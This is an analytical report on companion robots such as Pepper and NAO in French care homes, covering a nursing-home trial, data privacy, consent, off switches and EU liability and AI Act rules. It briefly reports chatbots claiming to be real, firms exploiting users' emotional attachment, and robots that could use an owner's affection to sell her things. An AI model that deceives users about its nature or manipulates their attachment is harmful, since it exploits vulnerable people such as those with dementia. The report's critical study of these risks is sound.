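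The reported number of participants also varies. The team recruited 37 people. Six had unusable data and three died, which leaves 28, but the summary gives 31 and the main table 37. Given a choice, 14 residents preferred Pepper and seven preferred the toy. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but if all 21 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

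The trial shows that a machine that sings, moves and uses a person's name holds attention better than a toy that sits still. It cannot show that simulated emotion contributed, because it did not compare Pepper with a version whose emotional displays were switched off, or with a carer singing.

Some residents asked where Pepper's bedroom was, or gave it nicknames such as "the youngest". One woman asked it for a glass of water, as if it were a care assistant. Another resident threatened to smash its face in, said it was obviously not human and told it to go and fool the others. Coeckelbergh's definition fits this ward best, since the same robot deceived some residents and not others.

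Some residents also became attached to Pepper. They followed it into other people's sessions, looked for it all day and kept asking for it on the following days. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that Pepper stimulated memory. That may be right, but it also means that people with dementia were missing a robot that the study was going to take away.

Of the 29 staff, 14 thought Pepper was more effective, four preferred the toy and 11 saw little difference to their workload. The staff did not feel that the robot saved them time. Some admitted that they envied it for taking over part of their work with residents, but they still let it do so.

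### COMETS, chatbots and the duty to inform

In 2024 COMETS asked French researchers for training in ethics, a reassessment of the pros and cons of humanoid form and simulated emotion, large long-term studies, independent work across disciplines, and an observatory to collect data on how people use social robots. Raja Chatila and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who were members of CERNA in 2014, helped prepare the opinion. Ten years later, the long-term evidence was still missing. Christine Noiville, who heads COMETS, said in CNRS's *Public research has to play a key watchdog role* that scientists had documented the subject very little. She also repeated Tisseron's charge in more commercial terms, saying that most of these products come from companies that want to strengthen attachment to protect their market share and exploit users' emotions.

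By then the products were mostly chatbots. COMETS counts them as social robots, and suggests that a physical robot that moves around a shared space is less suited to intimate conversation than a virtual one. This further weakens Gelin's case for a body, and makes attachment a bigger worry than it was with Pepper. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Emotional attachment appeared in 4,432 posts, about a fifth of the total. One user said that a chatbot had helped them through a very dark time, but the experiences were often bad, and some users grieved when a character disappeared. People who post about a chatbot are probably more involved with it than those who don't, so the figure of a fifth can't be applied to users in general.

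The same study found that some users were unhappy partly because they knew the character was artificial. The chatbot's claims to be real had made them want it to be real, and they had become attached to it despite knowing that it wasn't.

European law nevertheless relies largely on honesty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, deferred only certain parts of the article, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that the transparency rules apply whatever risk category a system falls into. The requirement changes almost nothing for Pepper, which fits the exception for obvious cases.

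The article's rule on emotion recognition is more useful. As Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* notes, anyone who uses such a system has to inform the people exposed to it. A visitor can see at once that Pepper is a robot without realising that it is estimating their mood. But the law does not require anyone to explain that the sympathy Pepper then shows is programmed, and some of the residents in the Val-de-Marne would have forgotten that explanation by the next session.

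## Personal data and responsibility for what a robot does, from 2015 to today

In 2012 Gelin proposed that a companion robot learn the habits of the elderly person it lived with and alert a doctor when those habits changed. This makes medical sense, because a woman who starts getting up five times a night, or stops cooking, may be ill well before she thinks of phoning anyone. But the robot can detect a change only if it has a record of what is normal for her, so it must also watch her on days when nothing is wrong, unlike an alarm pendant, which sends a signal only when its owner presses the button.

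Most Europeans disliked the idea of robots as minders. CERNA cites a 2012 survey that asked people to rate jobs for a robot from 0 to 10. Helping them at work scored 6.1 across the EU and 5.9 in France, while minding their children or elderly parents scored 2.0 across the EU and 1.5 in France. The question combined children and elderly parents, and hardly any respondents can have lived with a companion robot, but Gelin clearly had many people to persuade.

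CERNA accepted that monitoring could help people stay independent for longer. It wanted doctors, computer scientists and social scientists to weigh that benefit against the intrusion into private life. For some people, the alternative to monitoring by a robot is life in a nursing home, where staff would also monitor them.

### What the robot records and who might want it

According to CERNA, robots can capture pictures, voices, physiological measurements and locations. A robot that learns someone's habits also builds a record of her daily schedule, including when she sleeps, eats and has company. It also records her visitors and carers, who may never have agreed to it.

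*Les robots et la loi* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016) published the transcript of a hearing on robots that the French Parliament's technology assessment office held on 10 December 2015. Gelin was not among the speakers. Geoffrey Delcroix, from the data-protection authority CNIL, told the hearing that the main risk with connected devices came more from the gradual accumulation of trivial data, such as step counts and sleep cycles, than from the direct recording of medical data. For example, someone's weight over several years might help predict an illness.

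Gelin's proposal relies on this kind of inference. The robot would need to collect the same data whether a doctor used the inference to help the patient or an insurer used it to raise her premium.

Serge Tisseron, the psychiatrist who had attacked Pepper's marketing, warned the hearing that personal data would inevitably reach the manufacturers, who need it to fix bugs and improve their robots. This may not be inevitable. Jean-Pierre Merlet, a roboticist at the research institute Inria, pointed out that a doctor following a patient with a walking aid has no use for terabytes of data, only for a few indicators that show a trend. A companion robot could work out such indicators itself, delete the video and tell the doctor only that the patient is walking more slowly. That would keep most of the benefit of Gelin's idea and remove much of the risk, though engineers would still want the raw recordings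 whenever the robot made a mistake.

In the preamble to their 2016 book, which the French public information site Vie publique has put online, Gelin and Olivier Guilhem warned that some people might become too attached to an emotional robot. Because the robot has access to its owner's tastes and aspirations, they wrote, the data could be used to push the owner to buy things. This is a frank admission from two senior people at a robot company, but the preamble offers no remedy.

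Dolbeau-Bandin thought the rest of the book paid too little attention to personal data. By her account, it lists the exploitation of such data among the fears it tries to calm. She objected that the authors had not dealt adequately with how to decide what a robot may share, or with robots that collect data without their owners' knowledge, as she said robot vacuum cleaners do. Her criticism is fair. If a robot can use its owner's affection to sell her things, she needs to know who receives her data, and reassurance does not give her that information.

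*Data security and privacy en matière de robot* (2015), an article in the French gendarmerie's journal, explained that the law already required operators to declare to the CNIL any personal data that a robot recorded and kept, and to secure their premises and computer systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced most such declarations in 2018. It requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and it gives extra protection to health data, which can include conclusions about someone's health drawn from how they sleep.

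### Consent and the off switch

Delcroix told the hearing that nothing would be sadder than a robot asking its user to accept fifty pages of terms and conditions at the press of a button. He wanted a new form of consent for robots, but did not say what it should be.

Tisseron complained that manufacturers put the off switch behind the robot's neck, where someone in bed or in a wheelchair can hardly reach it. He wanted users to have a right to disconnect their robot, and a visible sign, such as the colour of its eyes, to show whether it was connected. He also objected that Pepper ("Piper" in the transcript), when switched off, dropped its head onto its chest and went limp, as if it had had a heart attack. He thought an elderly woman who saw this at bedtime would not switch it off again. The reaction of the therapist in the model flat in 2011, who exclaimed that NAO had died, suggests that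 his concern was reasonable.

Delcroix worried that designers might make it just as upsetting to stop a robot collecting data. Attachment then becomes a privacy problem, because people fond of a robot may feel cruel turning off its microphones.

An off switch conflicts with Gelin's proposal, since a robot that is off at night cannot detect a fall then. In recommendation AUT-1, CERNA tells researchers to consider when users may switch off some or all of a robot's functions, and in its report it asks whether the robot should ever be able to prevent them. A person who understands the risk should surely make the final decision, but it is much harder to say who should make it when the user has dementia.

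In recommendation GEN-5, CERNA asks anyone designing a system that can capture personal information to consider whether the system could include tools that help check that its use is legal. CERNA had in mind ways of tracing how people use the data, deleting it, keeping it anonymous and securing it in transit and storage. It admitted that no design can rule out misuse. Delcroix called privacy by design an imperative and credited CERNA with recommending it, although in GEN-5 CERNA only asks researchers to consider whether such tools are possible.

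### A movable good that learns

Gelin and Guilhem began their account of the law with the French Civil Code, which divides all property into movable and immovable goods. A robot is movable, so it is in the same legal category as microwave ovens and washing machines. They thought this classification was correct but incomplete, because a robot can do many tasks, interact with people, make decisions and learn, abilities that other objects have only separately.

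They acknowledged the risks of letting a robot make decisions. Programmers try to foresee every situation the robot will meet, which can work in a factory but probably not in a home. Even after a separate team has tested it, the robot may face a situation that nobody foresaw or, more worryingly, one that the programmers foresaw badly. In their example, from the film *RoboCop*, a security robot orders a man to drop his gun and shoots him after he has done so. Its designers had built it for the street, where it would have heard the gun hit the ground, but the man dropped it on a thick carpet.

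Gelin and Guilhem thought robots could overcome these limits by learning, because they could then correct their own mistakes. They added that people would then need systems to validate, verify and understand what the robots had learned.

The preamble leaves open whether the producer's liability should change if nobody can predict what owners will do with the robot, and whether owners should have to know enough to supervise it, or even hold a licence for certain models. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, the last chapter concludes that a robot cannot be responsible for an accident because its acts have a human origin, and that makers, sellers, buyers and users must think about their responsibilities together.

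The point about human origin is valuable because it means a company cannot blame its machine. The call for shared reflection is weaker, since the four parties do not know the robot equally well and an injured person needs someone to claim against. As a manufacturer, Gelin and Guilhem's employer also had an interest in sharing out the responsibility.

Others in France were working on the same problem. By 2014, a working group of industrialists, academics, lawyers and officials had listed possible changes to the rules, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. At the hearing, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer, said that existing law could handle most questions of liability, and that one law for all robots would be useless because they differ so much. Renaud Champion, speaking for the industry, warned that people would refuse to buy robots if they faced unlimited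 liability for them.

### Who answers for a missed fall

Suppose an elderly woman in a care home has had a companion robot for a year. She likes to sit on the carpet to sort her photographs. At first the robot raised the alarm whenever she did this, but each time she told it she was fine, so it learned that finding her on the floor was normal. One evening she falls on the carpet, breaks her hip and lies there until morning. The robot did not cause the fall, so any claim against its maker would have to concern the harm caused by the long wait.

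When an alarm fails to go off, somebody must first find out why. CERNA's recommendation AUT-7 requires researchers to build in tracing tools from the start, so that experts, operators and users can each get an explanation they understand. CERNA gave the example of a robot that wrongly decides to give someone first aid. It considered excellent records essential in such a case, both to improve the robot and to establish responsibility, but conceded that an autonomous robot's behaviour cannot be traced completely.

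A log that could settle the case would also describe the woman's private life in detail, so AUT-7 conflicts with the aim of GEN-5. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the log on the robot and overwrite it every few days. Saving recordings only when an alarm went off would not be enough, because the robot in this case never raised one. Stéphane Pénet, who represented French insurers at the hearing, wanted self-driving cars to carry a black box that all parties could consult and none of them owned. The same rule would suit robots in care homes, since otherwise the maker may control the evidence against itself.

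Gelin and Guilhem hold the people involved responsible, not the robot. The maker has to explain why a few reassuring words could cancel a safety function, and why nobody checked what the robot had learned. The software supplier must answer for the fall detector if it was at fault, though the book's list of parties, as Dolbeau-Bandin quotes it, does not name suppliers separately. The care home has to say whether it knew the robot's limits and whether it had cut its night rounds. The woman trained the robot, but she could not have known she was doing so. These are the right questions, but they do not determine who pays.

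In its resolution *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots an "electronic personality" in the long term. This legal status would make them responsible for compensating for the damage they cause, so the woman would claim against the robot instead. Because a robot has no money of its own, the maker, the supplier or the care home would have to pay into a fund or an insurance policy for it. She would owe nothing unless she owned the robot and had to insure it.

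Electronic personality might get the victim her money faster, but France already achieves this for road accidents without treating cars as persons. As Pénet explained, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim first and looks for someone else to blame afterwards. Electronic personality might also let a careless maker limit its losses to what it had paid into the fund. Nevejans had called the idea a false debate in 2015 because it hid the real questions. The 2017 resolution was not binding, the Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

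The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive comes much closer to Gelin and Guilhem's view, and it specifies who pays. It treats both the robot and software as products. The maker is liable for harm that a defect causes, even if it was not careless. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after its sale, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If the software supplier's component was defective, the supplier is also liable, and the woman could claim the full amount from either company.

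She would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be easier if the maker had advertised fall detection than if it had promised only companionship. A court could order the maker to disclose its records, and could presume a defect if she showed that one was likely and the technology made proof excessively difficult.

The directive would not normally cover the care home, because the home only used the robot. She would have to sue the home under French contract and negligence law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some such claims easier. A court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, but truthfully telling a robot that she was fine hardly counts as a fault.

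Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers only products that come onto the market after that date. NAO and Pepper robots already in use remain under the 1985 rules. Under those rules, a producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, which is an obvious defence for the maker of a robot that learned a mistake from its owner.

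### Emotion recognition at school and at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that such systems work and worried that employees and pupils are in a weak position to refuse them.

Under the Act, a shop may not use Pepper to judge the mood of its sales staff, but according to the Commission's guidelines the ban does not cover customers. A school may not use NAO to measure which pupils are bored, though a therapist working with autistic children might be able to rely on the medical exception. Under the guidelines, that exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress or well-being. Detecting pain or tiredness is not emotion recognition under the Act. Pepper's use of a list of rude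 words in the Val-de-Marne nursing homes probably was not either, because the program reacted to what residents said and not to how they sounded.

In a care home, the ban on inferring emotions protects the carers but apparently not the residents, even though they live with the robot. The ban does not apply in private homes, so Gelin's companion robot could still infer sadness from its owner's voice if it complied with the GDPR. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age or disability in a way likely to cause significant harm. That might apply to a robot that used a lonely owner's affection to sell her expensive things, but probably not if the purchases were small.

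### When the maker disappears

Gelin and Guilhem assumed in their list of responsible parties that the maker would still exist. SoftBank sold Aldebaran to the German company United Robotics Group in 2022. A Paris court ordered Aldebaran's liquidation in June 2025, and Shenzhen-based Maxvision bought its core assets, including NAO and Pepper, that summer.

A robot keeps working when its maker fails, but its owner loses the company that promised repairs and updates. The sale gave owners a new company to approach for parts and software, but not necessarily the same rights, because a buyer of assets in a French liquidation does not automatically take over every customer's contract. If the woman in the care home had owned an Aldebaran robot, she would have had to claim against a bankrupt company or its insurer. The compulsory insurance that the European Parliament also suggested in 2017 would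 have helped her more than giving the robot electronic personality.

Updates matter for privacy as well as convenience. CERNA had warned in recommendation GEN-6 that researchers must allow for malicious attacks, which can have physical consequences when the target is a robot. In 2018 the security firm IOActive showed it could install ransomware on a NAO. A robot with cameras and microphones that no longer receives security fixes is safest disconnected from the internet, though it may then lose some functions.

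When a company fails, the GDPR still protects the personal data it held and binds the liquidator and any buyer. Sending Europeans' data to China requires additional safeguards because the EU has not recognised Chinese data protection as adequate. But an owner who wanted Aldebaran to delete a recording would now have to find out who held it. A second-hand NAO may also still have the previous household's faces in its memory unless someone has erased them.
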